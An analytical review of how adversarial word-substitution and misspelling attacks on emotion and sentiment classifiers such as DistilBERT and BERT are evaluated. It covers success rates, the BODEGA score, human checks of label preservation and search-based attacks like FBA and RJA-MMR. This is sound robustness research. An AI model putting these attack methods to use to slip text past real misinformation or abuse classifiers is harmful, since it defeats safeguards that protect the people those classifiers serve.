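The attack fools A on all ten texts with 20 changes, a mean of 2.0 per text. It fools B on four texts with four changes, a mean of 1.0. B is at least as hard to fool as A on every text, but its mean is lower because the attack fails on all the texts that need more than one change. Someone who saw only the means would wrongly conclude that B takes half as many changes to fool.

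One remedy is to compare the models only on texts where the attack fooled both. In this example, those are texts 1 to 4, and both models have a mean of 1.0. B no longer looks weaker than A, but the comparison leaves out the six texts on which the attack fooled only A. A report must therefore also give the success rates, which are 100 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B.

Another remedy is to keep the failures and record each as "more than five words". Statisticians call such values censored, and they treat the survival times of patients who outlive a medical study the same way. The researcher can no longer calculate a mean but can still report a median, which is two words for A and more than five for B. The researcher can also plot the share of texts on which the attack succeeds against the number of changes allowed.

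| Changed words allowed | A fooled | B fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 100% | 40% |

This curve is like the one for query budgets, but it counts changed words instead of queries. The censored values apply to one attack only, because another search might find a two-word change that fools B on text 5. Percentage limits complicate the calculation because they allow more changes in longer texts. With a limit of 20 per cent, a failure means "more than two words" for a ten-word tweet and "more than eight" for a 40-word one. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in survival analysis, can combine such values, but it assumes that a text's limit is unrelated to how hard the text is to attack. That assumption may fail because both depend on length.

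The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. Against DistilBERT on the Emotion dataset, Ni and colleagues (2023) report that BAE changed 7.7 per cent of the words and the particle swarm attack 12.0 per cent. These averages cover different sets of texts, because BAE succeeded on 63 per cent of the texts and the particle swarm attack on 95 per cent. Suppose the particle swarm attack succeeded wherever BAE did and also changed 7.7 per cent of the words there. To average 12.0 per cent overall, it would have had to change about 20 per cent of the words in the other texts on which it succeeded, or roughly four words per tweet. That is within the paper's limit of 25 per cent, so the two attacks may have changed the same share of words in the texts where both succeeded.

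The paper's own attack has both the highest success rate, 99 per cent, and the lowest modification rate, 7.3 per cent. Leaving out hard texts cannot explain the low modification rate, because almost none were left out.

### The BODEGA score

Przybyła and colleagues combine success and similarity in one number, the BODEGA score. They developed it for a benchmark of the same name, which tests classifiers that detect misinformation. The usual method sets a minimum similarity and counts the successes above it, but no single minimum guarantees that the original label still applies. The BODEGA score has no minimum and instead gives each success a value between 0 and 1:

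$$\text{BODEGA score} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic score} \times \text{character score}$$

Confusion is 1 if the victim's decision changed and 0 if it did not. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model that rates how well one text preserves the meaning of another. Its training included contradictions, so it should be better than a plain sentence encoder at detecting a small edit such as an added "not". The character score is the character similarity defined above. The final result is the average over all attacked texts, and a high average means a strong attack or a weak victim.

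The final score avoids the selection problem because a failed attack counts as 0. In the example of models A and B, suppose the product of the two similarity scores is 0.9 for one changed word, 0.8 for two and 0.7 for three. The average is then 0.80 for A and 0.36 for B, which correctly shows that B is more robust. The problem returns when a paper reports the semantic and character scores separately, because Przybyła and colleagues average these only over texts where the decision changed.

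Multiplying the measures also hides how an attack reached its score. The table gives averages over four victim classifiers on the task of recognising strongly partisan news articles. The SCPN attack paraphrases whole sentences.

| Attack | BODEGA score | Confusion | Semantic score | Character score | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 910 |
| Genetic | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1,741 |
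| BAE | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 589 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 391 |
| SCPN | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 12 |

The genetic attack and BAE have almost the same score, but the genetic attack changes the decision much more often and BAE preserves more of the meaning. An attack that succeeds on half the texts with no visible change would have the same score as one that succeeds on every text with a similarity of 0.5. The victim model has a real weakness on half the texts in the first case, but it may have none in the second, because the original labels may no longer fit the altered texts. The parts of the score are still worth combining, because SCPN would look like an excellent attack if judged by confusion and queries alone.

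A high score doesn't guarantee that the original label still fits the text either. Przybyła and colleagues read the 80 highest-scoring texts from BERT-Attack's runs against a BiLSTM, 20 from each of their four tasks, and found that 14 had changed substantially in meaning. An attack can also score low even though it preserves meaning. The *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, by Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), describes a competition that ranked attacks by this score. An attack that swapped letters for look-alike characters came last, although human judges rated it highly for preserving the content. The final score alone doesn't show which of its three parts caused the low ranking.

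The main BODEGA paper advises caution about semantic scores on Twitter threads about rumours, because the language is so far from ordinary prose. *Palöri at CheckThat! 2024 Shared Task 6* (He, Song and Massey, 2024), an entry in the same competition, reports low semantic scores on tweets about COVID-19 and attributes them to web addresses, hashtags and emojis that have no close substitutes. Its character scores were high on every task, so they did little to distinguish the attacks. Character scores vary more on very short texts, but partly because of spelling overlap that is unrelated to meaning. Replacing "wonderful" with "lovely" in "made a wonderful new friend" gives a score of 0.74, while "awful" would give 0.78 because it shares more letters with "wonderful".

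## Whether the altered text still expresses the same emotion

Edit counts, similarity scores and perplexity don't measure whether a reader would still find the same emotion in the altered text. Without knowing this, we can't interpret the attack success rate, because a classifier that stops predicting joy has made a mistake only if the text is still joyful.

The argument from a successful attack to a fault in the classifier has four steps:

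1. The victim labelled the original text correctly, for example as joy.
2. It gives the altered text another label.
3. The altered text still expresses joy.
4. Therefore the new label is wrong.

An attack program confirms steps 1 and 2 by comparing labels, but it cannot check step 3, label preservation, which requires that human readers still give the altered text its original label. Constraints on the substitutes make label preservation more likely but do not guarantee it.

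If the emotion did change, the program's count can have the opposite meaning.

| | Victim changes its answer | Victim keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Readers keep the original label | Error, counted as a success | Correct, counted as a failure |
| Readers choose another label | Often correct, but counted as a success | Error, but counted as a failure |

Suppose an attack changes "i feel wonderful" to "i feel awful". A model that takes account of the new word correctly switches its prediction from joy to sadness, but the program records a successful attack. A model that mostly ignores the word still predicts joy, which is now wrong, but the program records a failed attack, making this model appear more robust than the first.

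### Two texts from the Emotion dataset

Ni and colleagues (2024) report the results of nine attacks on DistilBERT for "made a wonderful new friend", the text from the previous section. The table gives eight of them.

| Altered text | Outcome | Probability of the original label |
|---|---|---|
| made a lovely new friend | Success | 0.8% |
| doomed a wonderful new friend | Success | 0.9% |
| made a nasty new friend | Success | 4.3% |
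| made a strange new friend | Success | 5.0% |
| made a beautiful new friend | Failure | 94% |
| made a good brand friend | Failure | 95% |
| introduced a beautiful new friend | Failure | 95% |
| seduce a wonderful raw admirer | Failure | 99% |

Three of the four successful attacks probably changed the emotion. Few readers would find joy in making a nasty friend or dooming a wonderful one, and a strange friend suggests surprise or unease. DistilBERT kept its original prediction when the new word was "beautiful" or "good", as a reader would. On this text, most of the attacks show the classifier responding sensibly to the words that carry the emotion.

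The "lovely" example is harder to judge. A reader would probably still call the text joyful, so the classifier seems to have made a real error. But the Emotion dataset has a separate class for love, and in what appears to be a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a text about hair with "a lovely natural looking shine" is labeled love. DistilBERT may have learned to associate "lovely" with love from its training data. The paper does not give the new label, but if it was love, the prediction was arguably consistent with the dataset's labeling. Whether it counts as an error depends on whether it is judged against readers' interpretations or the dataset's labels.

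The 2023 paper by Ni and colleagues has a longer example, in which a writer who is "not feeling particularly sociable" after days in hiding goes out to meet people. The attacked model is again DistilBERT.

| Words replaced | Outcome | Probability of the original label |
|---|---|---|
| "feeling" by "being", "sociable" by "happy" | Failure | 77% |
| "feeling" by "palpate" | Success | 21% |
| "sociable" by "sympathetic", "couple" by "few" | Success | 13% |
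| "sociable" by "lonely" | Success | 11% |
| "feeling" by "considering", "folks" by "dudes" | Success | 7% |
| "feeling" by "sensing" | Success | 0.6% |

The paper doesn't name the original label. It may be joy, since the classifier's prediction changed little when "happy" replaced "sociable". Joy would be an odd label for a dazed writer who does not feel sociable, but the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face gives that label to a similar text, which says that drugs "didnt exactly make me feel sociable at all". If the original label was already doubtful, it makes little sense to ask whether the attack preserved it.

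The change to "lonely" also may not make the text sadder, because the word follows "not". Someone who is "not feeling particularly lonely" is, if anything, better off than someone who is not feeling sociable. If the classifier's prediction changed to sadness, it may have responded to "lonely" without accounting for the negation, which would be a real error.

The best evidence of a weakness comes from "sensing", which makes the sentence clumsy but leaves the writer's emotional state unchanged, yet the probability of the original label fell to 0.6 per cent. Even "palpate", which makes the phrase nonsensical, adds no new emotion. Genuine errors and justified changes of label can therefore occur on the same dataset with the same type of victim model, and both count towards the success rate.

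### How often human readers keep the label

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran the largest of the human checks here for *TCAB*, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks. They ran twelve attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on three sentiment datasets and three datasets of abusive comments. For each combination of attack, model and dataset, they drew 30 altered texts at random, or 15 for the long IMDB reviews. Five crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 without seeing the original. A positive review kept its label if the median score was above 3, and a negative review kept its label if the median was below 3. A review that became neutral therefore counted as having lost its label.

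Of the 5,581 texts in this sample, 67.6 per cent kept their label, but the rate was about 51 per cent for sentiment and 81 per cent for abuse. The table shows the percentage of labels kept for five of the attacks. SST-2 contains short extracts from film reviews, "Climate" contains tweets about climate change, and the last three columns cover abusive comments.

| Attack | SST-2 | IMDB | Climate | Hatebase | Wikipedia | Civil Comments |
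|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31 | 45 | 48 | 78 | 79 | 74 |
| TextFooler | 43 | 41 | 54 | 82 | 74 | 80 |
| Particle swarm | 52 | 49 | 52 | 81 | 73 | 78 |
| DeepWordBug | 58 | 80 | 48 | 87 | 84 | 84 |
| Pruthi and others | 61 | 50 | 57 | 84 | 78 | 79 |

Two examples from the benchmark suggest why abuse labels more often remain correct after an attack. In one abusive comment, TextBugger changed "moron" to "moon" and the classifier no longer labeled the comment toxic. The comment still called its readers fools without brains, so a human would still call it abusive. In a film review, BAE changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied" in the phrase "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". The review's sentiment depended on that word, so the classifier was right to switch from negative to positive.

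TCAB contains no emotion data, but tweets in the Emotion dataset are probably more like the film reviews than the abuse data, because a single word often decides the label and, with six classes, the label can change in more ways. Word-level attacks therefore probably preserve emotion labels less often than they preserve abuse labels.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reach a much harsher verdict, partly because they asked a different question. They attacked BERT with TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE on news articles and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. Crowd workers then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether individual replacements from the successful attacks preserved the meaning. For each attack, they saw 100 replacements as bare word pairs and another 100 with a few words of context.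 A replacement was valid if its average score was at least 5, "somewhat agree". With context, 24 per cent of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5, compared with 13 per cent for PWWS, 7 per cent for BERT-Attack and 3 per cent for BAE.

The paper's headline figure, that 96 to 99 per cent of the attacks did not preserve meaning, is an extrapolation from these ratings. Hauser and colleagues called an attack valid only if every replacement in it was valid. If a share *p*(*i*) of successful attacks changed *i* words, and each replacement is valid with probability *q*, the share of valid attacks is approximately

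$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

With *q* = 0.24, a text with one changed word is valid 24 per cent of the time, one with two changed words about 6 per cent and one with three about 1.4 per cent. The estimate averaged around 4 per cent over all of TextFooler's successes and around 1 per cent over BAE's.

The formula treats replacements as independent, which they are not. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the assumption makes their estimates of the share of valid attacks too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes in one sentence. The number of changes matters more for emotion tweets. Attacks on the Emotion dataset changed only about two words per tweet on average, so the same *q* would give a higher share of valid attacks than 4 per cent.

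A replacement can also change a text's meaning without changing its label. "i feel sad about my exam" and "i feel sad about my interview" mean different things but express the same emotion. A strict rater would reject this replacement, but a classifier that switched from sadness to joy would still be wrong. The 96 to 99 per cent figure therefore can't be read as the share of attacks that changed the correct label. TCAB's design is better for measuring that share because its raters judged the label itself.

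Hauser and colleagues also tested how much the attacks depend on poor substitutes by adding TextFooler's minimum cosine similarity of 0.5 between the embeddings of the original word and its substitute to the other three attacks. On the news articles, the success rate fell from 65 to 16 per cent for PWWS, from 79 to 21 per cent for BERT-Attack and from 14 to 0.3 per cent for BAE. Most of the successful attacks had needed at least one substitute below this threshold.

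According to Hauser and colleagues, John Morris and others (2020) looked for the level of similarity at which raters agree, on average, that a change preserves meaning, and arrived at 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences. However, Hauser and colleagues point out that these strict thresholds also exclude replacements that raters accepted at lower similarities. A threshold can make a sample of altered texts cleaner, but readers still need to judge the texts.

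Hauser and colleagues built a defence in two steps. During training, they added copies of the texts with many of the important words replaced by random neighbours from the embedding. At test time, they made eight versions of each input with random neighbouring words swapped in, and added up the classifier's scores. TextFooler's success rate on the news articles fell from 85 per cent to 52 per cent with the first step and to 4 per cent with both, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. With both steps, TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack all had success rates below 5 per cent on both datasets.

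They take this as further evidence that the attacks work mainly by feeding the model unfamiliar text. It shows that much of the weakness is easy to repair, but it provides little evidence about whether the original successes were valid, because this kind of defence can stop changes whether or not they preserve the label.

### The valid success rate

The valid success rate counts only the successes that readers confirm. With *n*_c correctly labelled texts and *n*_s successes, as before, and *n*_v successes that preserve the label,

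$$\text{valid success rate} = \frac{n_v}{n_c} = \frac{n_s}{n_c} \times \frac{n_v}{n_s}$$

The last expression is the ordinary attack success rate times the share of successes that preserve the label. Readers can estimate that share by judging a random sample of the successes instead of every text.

Suppose a researcher attacks two victims on the same 500 tweets, all of which both had labelled correctly.

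| | Victim A | Victim B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 450 | 400 |
| Attack success rate | 90% | 80% |
| Successes that preserve the label | 180 (40%) | 240 (60%) |
| Valid success rate | 36% | 48% |

A is easier to fool by the ordinary rate, but B is easier to fool by the valid rate. This can happen if A's predictions depend heavily on emotion words, so that the attack usually succeeds by replacing "hopeful" with a gloomy word, while B's predictions change easily when neutral words such as "feeling" are altered. The ranking reverses whenever the ratio of B's share of label-preserving successes to A's is greater than the ratio of A's success rate to B's. Here, A's success rate is 1.125 times B's, so a share of 46 per cent for B would be enough.

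The figures in TCAB show a similar reversal between two attacks on SST-2. TextFooler, which replaces words, succeeded on 94 per cent of texts, and DeepWordBug, which misspells them, succeeded on 79 per cent. Readers kept the label on 43 per cent of the texts altered by TextFooler and 58 per cent of those altered by DeepWordBug. Multiplying the two rates for each attack gives valid success rates of about 40 per cent for TextFooler and 46 per cent for DeepWordBug, so when only texts that kept their label are counted, the misspellings fooled the classifiers at least as often as the word replacements.

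TextFooler's apparent lead of 15 points has disappeared, but the new order is far from certain. With at most 90 rated texts per attack, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points. TextFooler also ran on far fewer texts than DeepWordBug (roughly 5,900 attempts against 94,000, judging by the published counts).

The same calculation for the three victims, over all attacks and datasets, removes most of the difference between them.

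| Victim | Attack success rate | Labels kept | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63% | 68.9% | 43.4% |
| RoBERTa | 66% | 65.4% | 43.2% |
| XLNet | 61% | 68.6% | 41.8% |

RoBERTa looks the easiest to fool before the correction but is level with BERT afterwards. The products are rough, because the success rates cover all attempts while the human sample gave equal weight to each attack and nearly every dataset. Even so, Asthana and colleagues call XLNet the most robust of the three based on a 5-point range that shrinks to less than 2 points after the correction.

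A valid success rate can also understate how often the victim can be fooled. An attack stops at the first altered text that changes the victim's answer, whether or not the text still fits its original label. BAE stopped at "made a nasty new friend", which readers would reject. The text "made a lovely new friend" also fooled DistilBERT, and some readers would accept it. If invalid successes are removed afterwards, the "nasty" text counts as a failure, even though a search that rejected it might have gone on to find "lovely". The rate therefore measures only how often this particular attack produced a valid adversarial example.

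### When the ordinary success rate is still informative

Misspellings usually keep the label, which is an argument for the ordinary rate. In an example from TCAB, the original review was "the acting is amateurish". A word-level attack changed the last word to "enthusiastic", which reverses the verdict. DeepWordBug changed it to "aateurish", which readers would still recognise as criticism, but the classifier labelled the review "positive" with 91 per cent confidence.

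This defence works if readers can still recognise the word. The figures for DeepWordBug in TCAB are consistent with this on abusive comments (84 to 87 per cent) and IMDB (80 per cent). The 58 per cent on SST-2 suggests that the defence may fail on short texts, where a few damaged words can obscure most of the content. Some edits also produce a different word. Swapping two letters turns "scared" into "sacred", and changing one turns "sad" into "mad", which moves the text from sadness to anger. Random letter edits will occasionally do this, and a dictionary check can find such cases.

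Invalid successes may inflate every victim's rate by the same proportion, in which case the absolute numbers would be wrong but the ranking would be right. This requires the share of label-preserving successes to be about equal for all the victims. In TCAB that share ranged only from 65 to 69 per cent, but the victims were three closely related transformers, and even that small range was enough to move RoBERTa out of first place.

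The assumption is less safe when the victim models differ more. An attack usually needs more changes to fool a more robust model, and each change may alter the label. If each replacement independently keeps the label with a probability of 0.8, one replacement keeps it 80 per cent of the time and three keep it 51 per cent of the time. The ordinary success rate would then exaggerate the more robust model's vulnerability more than the other model's. A very large gap can remain after correcting for label changes. With success rates of 95 and 40 per cent, the order would reverse only if successful attacks on the second model preserved the label more than twice as often as those on the first.

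The third defence is that people do send classifiers strange text, including typing errors, slang, poor translations and sentences by language learners. "Not sensing particularly sociable" is odd, but a person could write it, and a reader would understand it. A classifier that gets such a sentence wrong has a practical problem.

That is a fair point as long as readers agree on the emotion. If they can't find one, as might happen with "seduce a wonderful raw admirer", no label is wrong, and we can at most expect the classifier to have low confidence. The attack success rate is also a poor estimate of how often the odd text people normally write causes errors. The attack program tries dozens or hundreds of versions and reports one that worked, whereas people don't choose their typos to mislead the classifier. To estimate the everyday error rate, a researcher would need to collect real misspellings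 and odd phrasings, or generate them at random.

### Disagreement before any attack

A human check can make an attack look worse than it is if readers would have rejected the original label anyway. This may have happened with the climate tweets in TCAB. Readers kept the label on 44 to 58 per cent of the altered tweets for each of the twelve attacks, and DeepWordBug's misspellings, at 48 per cent, did no better than most word replacements. If the attacks had caused most of the rejections, the misspellings should have done better, as they did on IMDB. Readers may have disagreed with many of the dataset's labels, but the human sample contained only altered texts, so there is no rate for unaltered ones to compare with.

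For emotion data, this baseline is likely to be low because the GoEmotions raters often disagreed. Some of the hashtag-based labels in the Emotion dataset are also hard to guess from the text. In the copy on Hugging Face, "i still feel stressed" is labeled anger, "i feel vain" is labeled sadness, and "i want to avoid feeling terrified" is labeled fear. A careful reader could choose fear for the first and joy for the second.

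Suppose an attack succeeds on 100 tweets. Different readers label the original and altered versions of each tweet, so that nobody remembers an earlier answer.

| Readers' label for the original tweet | Tweets | Altered version has the dataset's label |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the dataset's label | 75 | 57 |
| Different from the dataset's label | 25 | 3 |

Readers disagreed with the dataset's label on 25 of the 100 tweets before the attack. For the other 75, they still chose the dataset's label for 57 (76 per cent) after the attack. If the researcher had shown readers only the altered versions, she would have found that they chose the dataset's label for 60 per cent of all the tweets, and she might have blamed the attack for the other 40 per cent.

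Even 76 per cent slightly understates how many altered tweets keep their emotion, because two groups of readers don't always agree about the same text. To measure this disagreement, the researcher can show the 75 original tweets to a new group. If this group gives the same label to 69 of them, or 92 per cent, ordinary disagreement accounts for 8 of the 24 points lost and the attack accounts for the other 16.

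When calculating the valid success rate, a researcher who removes tweets with disputed labels from the successful attacks must also remove them from the failed ones. The simplest way is to have readers label the original tweets before the attack, and to attack only those with an agreed label. The result then applies only to clear expressions of emotion, which may be easier for the classifier than the rest.

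Raters' answers also depend on what they are shown and asked. Hauser and colleagues warn that raters who compare two long texts with a few small differences tend to call them similar without looking closely, and recommend showing the changed passage. To test whether the original label still fits, readers need only the altered text and the list of emotions. A reader who must choose one of six labels may pick love for "made a lovely new friend" but accept joy if asked whether it also fits. Recording both answers separates texts that lost their original emotion from texts that shifted to a similar one.

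A large language model could do this labelling far more cheaply than people. But it is also a text classifier, so a replacement that misled the attacked classifier may also mislead the language model. If both gave the same wrong label, the researcher would discard a genuine adversarial example as invalid. Before relying on the language model's labels, she would have to compare them with human labels on altered texts as well as ordinary ones, since good agreement on ordinary tweets doesn't show that the model can correctly label text like "not palpate particularly sociable".

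## What has been measured on emotion datasets

Two papers by the same three researchers (Ni and colleagues, 2023 and 2024) test many attacks on the Emotion dataset. Each introduces a new word-level attack and compares it with older ones, and both attack the same two classifiers. *Emoti-Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tests BERT, RoBERTa and five large language models on GoEmotions by adding emojis to the comments. None of the three studies tests misspellings, so they don't show how often character-level attacks fool emotion classifiers.

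### The victims and the rules

On the Emotion dataset, the attacked models are the DistilBERT classifier and the LSTM described earlier, with clean accuracies of 97 and 93 per cent. The DistilBERT model is publicly available on Hugging Face. The LSTM is small, with 100-dimensional word vectors and a 128-dimensional hidden state. The two models differ in architecture, size and pretraining, so a gap between their results can't be attributed to any one of these.

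Ni and colleagues (2023) limit changes to 25 per cent of the words and count an attack as successful only if the altered text has a Universal Sentence Encoder similarity above 0.5 to the original. The 2024 paper lists no such limits among its settings. Neither paper gives the number of texts attacked, so the exact margin of error for the results can't be calculated.

### Random search instead of greedy search

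The new attack in the 2023 paper is the Fraud's Bargain Attack, or FBA. It makes random edits and decides after each one whether to keep it:

1. It picks a type of edit: a substitution with probability 0.6, an insertion with 0.2 or a removal with 0.2.
2. It picks a position at random, favouring words whose deletion most lowers the victim's score for the correct label.
3. For a substitution, it draws the new word from a masked language model or from the nearest neighbours in BERT's embeddings, with equal weight on the two sources.
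4. It compares the new text with the current one and accepts or rejects the edit.

The comparison uses a score π that rewards both damage to the prediction and similarity to the original text *x*. If *p*_y is the probability of the correct label and *K* is the number of classes, then

$$\pi(x') \propto R(x') + \lambda \cdot \text{similarity}(x', x), \qquad R(x') = \begin{cases} 1 - p_y(x') & \text{if } p_y(x') > 1/K \\ 1 - 1/K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

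The attack moves from the current text *x*_t to the proposed text *x′* with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(x')}{\pi(x_t)} \cdot \frac{q(x_t \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x_t)}\right)$$

where *q* is the probability of proposing one text from the other. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way of drawing samples from a complicated distribution.

Suppose λ is 1 and the proposals are equally likely in both directions. The current text has a joy probability of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.95, so its score is 0.40 + 0.95 = 1.35. The proposed text has a joy probability of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.78, so its score is 0.30 + 0.78 = 1.08. The proposed text is worse on both measures, and a greedy search would reject it, but FBA accepts it with probability 1.08/1.35, or 0.8. Accepting a worse text sometimes lets FBA escape a dead end that would stop TextFooler or PWWS. At the end, FBA picks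 the successful text with the smallest modification.

On two-class sentiment data, *R* stops rising at the 1/*K* cut-off, which is exactly where the label changes. On emotion data with six classes, the label can change well before the correct label's probability falls to one sixth, so the attack can still increase *R* by lowering that probability further after it has succeeded.

RJA-MMR, the attack in the 2024 paper, has two parts. The Reversible Jump Attack (RJA) adds or removes one changed word at a time, so its random search also covers how many words to change. It accepts only substitutes that appear both in HowNet and among the 30 best suggestions of a large RoBERTa model, and it scores each text by multiplying (1 − *p*_y) by the text's similarity to the original. The second part, MMR, tries to restore original words and then tries other substitutes for the words still changed.

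### DistilBERT against the LSTM

The table gives attack success rates on the Emotion dataset from Ni and colleagues (2023), ordered by success against DistilBERT. "Random edits only" is FBA without the acceptance rule. The last two columns are calculated from the success rates and the clean accuracies. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Attack | Success, DistilBERT | Success, LSTM | Gap | Accuracy under attack, DistilBERT | Accuracy under attack, LSTM |
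|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits only | 44.9 | 83.1 | 38 | 53.4 | 15.7 |
| A2T | 48.1 | 81.1 | 33 | 50.4 | 17.6 |
| BAE | 62.7 | 85.3 | 23 | 36.2 | 13.6 |
| Faster genetic | 78.2 | 90.1 | 12 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 85.9 | 95.1 | 9 | 13.7 | 4.5 |
| PWWS | 91.8 | 98.2 | 6 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| Particle swarm | 94.8 | 99.0 | 4 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| CLARE | 99.1 | 97.1 | −2 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| FBA | 99.2 | 100.0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

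Converting the success rates to accuracy under attack requires an assumption, because the paper doesn't say whether they leave out texts that the victim mislabelled before the attack. The table assumes they do, which is the usual definition. The rates can't be successful attacks on correctly labelled texts divided by all texts, because then none could exceed the LSTM's clean accuracy of 93 per cent, and five of the nine do. If the paper instead counted texts that were already mislabelled as successes, accuracy under attack would be 100 minus the success rate. Under A2T, that would give 51.9 per cent for DistilBERT and 18.9 per cent for the LSTM, only slightly above the figures in the table.

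The LSTM is easier to fool under eight of the nine attacks, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the attack. The difference is 33 points under A2T and 4 points under the particle swarm attack.

The gap shrinks partly because two rates close to 100 per cent can't be far apart. But under A2T, 51.9 per cent of the attacked texts survive with DistilBERT and 18.9 per cent with the LSTM, a ratio of 2.7 to 1, and the ratio is 4.6 to 1 under PWWS and 5.2 to 1 under the particle swarm attack. DistilBERT's relative advantage therefore doesn't shrink as the attacks get stronger until the last two rows. Those later ratios rest on very few surviving texts, however, and a handful more or fewer would change them a lot.

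The first and last rows of the table show most clearly that the search matters. The two attacks propose edits in the same way and face the same limits, but only FBA chooses which edits to keep. That choice raises the success rate by 54 points against DistilBERT but by only 17 against the LSTM. Random edits are enough to fool the LSTM on most texts, while DistilBERT can be fooled on nearly every text but it takes a better search to find the edits that work.

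Two attacks that are about equally strong against one classifier can show different gaps between that classifier and another. Ni and colleagues (2024) also tested TextFooler, which succeeded on 90.1 per cent of texts against DistilBERT and 91.5 per cent against the LSTM, a gap of 1.4 percentage points. PWWS succeeded on 91.8 per cent against DistilBERT and 98.2 per cent against the LSTM, a gap of 6.4 points. The two attacks take their substitutes from different sources and apply different constraints.

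### The two attacks that favour the LSTM

CLARE succeeds slightly less often against the LSTM than against DistilBERT, but this may be due to the experiment's similarity limit rather than any greater robustness. The paper discards altered texts whose similarity to the original is 0.5 or lower and counts them as failures. The remaining texts have an average similarity of 0.82 for DistilBERT and only 0.56 for the LSTM. With an average that low, fewer than a third of the LSTM texts can have a similarity above 0.7, so most are close to the limit. CLARE probably also changed the LSTM's answer on some of the texts that were discarded.

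The other exception is RJA in the 2024 paper, which succeeds on 97.1 per cent of texts against DistilBERT and 94.9 per cent against the LSTM. This 2.2-point gap could be due to chance, depending on the sample size, which the paper does not report. The margin of error on the gap would be about 2.4 points with 500 independent texts per victim and about 1.2 points with 1,900. The order also changes back when the second part of the attack is added, with RJA-MMR succeeding on 97.3 per cent of texts against DistilBERT and 99.3 per cent against the LSTM. The 33-point gap under A2T would be far outside the margin of error even with only 100 texts.

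### Matching figures under different names

The two papers share most of their older attacks, so their results can be checked against each other. The table gives the attacks' success rates (%) on the Emotion dataset, first for DistilBERT and then for the LSTM, and the seconds per text for DistilBERT. MHA is a 2019 attack that also uses Metropolis–Hastings sampling.

| Attack | Success, 2023 paper | Success, 2024 paper | Seconds, 2023 | Seconds, 2024 |
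|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 48.1 / 81.1 | – | 162.4 | – |
| Original genetic | – | 48.1 / 81.1 | – | – |
| Faster genetic | 78.2 / 90.1 | 78.2 / 90.1 | 414.0 | 162.4 |
| MHA | – | 77.1 / 95.1 | – | 414.0 |
| BAE | 62.7 / 85.3 | 68.7 / 85.3 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| BERT-Attack | 85.9 / 95.1 | 85.9 / 97.1 | 707.9 | 707.9 |
| CLARE | 99.1 / 97.1 | – | 130.5 | – |
| PWWS | 91.8 / 98.2 | 91.8 / 98.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
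| Particle swarm | 94.8 / 99.0 | 94.3 / 99.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

The rates for A2T in Ni and colleagues (2023) are the same, to one decimal place, as those for the original genetic attack in Ni and colleagues (2024). They match for both victim models on the emotion data, the news texts and the short film-review extracts, which makes six pairs. Six matches by chance are unlikely, because the attacks are very different: A2T is guided by gradients and the genetic attack by a population search.

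A similar overlap may explain why the papers disagree about the running time of the faster genetic attack. The 2024 paper lists 162.4 seconds for this attack, the time previously reported for A2T. It also lists the attack's own earlier time of 414.0 seconds under MHA, as if the values had shifted by one column. A time of 162 seconds would also be surprising for A2T, which was designed to be fast enough to use during training.

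The first paper reports rates against the LSTM of 95.1 per cent for BERT-Attack and 97.1 per cent for CLARE. The second reports 97.1 per cent for BERT-Attack and 95.1 per cent for MHA. If the first paper swapped its two values, CLARE's true rate against the LSTM would be 95.1 per cent, and the apparent gap between that and its higher rate against DistilBERT would be larger.

Neither paper explains these matches, and readers can't tell from the tables alone which labels are right. The 33-point gap therefore can't safely be attributed to A2T in particular, but the matches don't undermine the general finding that most attacks fool the LSTM more often.

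The two papers disagree on some results that should match. Both report a success rate of 98.2 per cent for PWWS, which makes no random choices, against the LSTM. But the first paper reports that PWWS changed 19.0 per cent of the words, and the second reports 11.3 per cent. Different settings could explain this, but then the success rates would probably differ too.

So many of the figures are identical that the second paper probably reuses results from the first rather than replicating them. Ni's doctoral thesis, *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (2024), presents both attacks in successive chapters and lists FBA as both a 2023 conference paper and a 2024 journal article. A reader who finds the same experiments in several of these publications could easily count them as separate evidence.

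### Attacks that aim for one emotion

All the rates given so far for the Emotion dataset come from untargeted attacks, but Ni and colleagues (2024) also ran targeted ones. The only change RJA-MMR needs for this is to replace 1 − *p*_y in its score, the drop in the correct label's probability, with the probability of the target label.

| Attack | What counts as success | DistilBERT | LSTM | Gap in points |
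|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Any wrong label | 91.8% | 98.2% | 6 |
| PWWS | One chosen label | 21.2% | 32.6% | 11 |
| RJA-MMR | Any wrong label | 97.3% | 99.3% | 2 |
| RJA-MMR | One chosen label | 28.0% | 57.1% | 29 |

Attacks that must produce one specific emotion (targeted attacks) separate the victim models much more clearly than attacks that can cause any error (untargeted attacks). Under RJA-MMR, untargeted success rates are nearly the same for DistilBERT and the LSTM, but targeted attacks succeed about twice as often against the LSTM. Targeted success rates are useful for comparing architectures because they are far below 100%.

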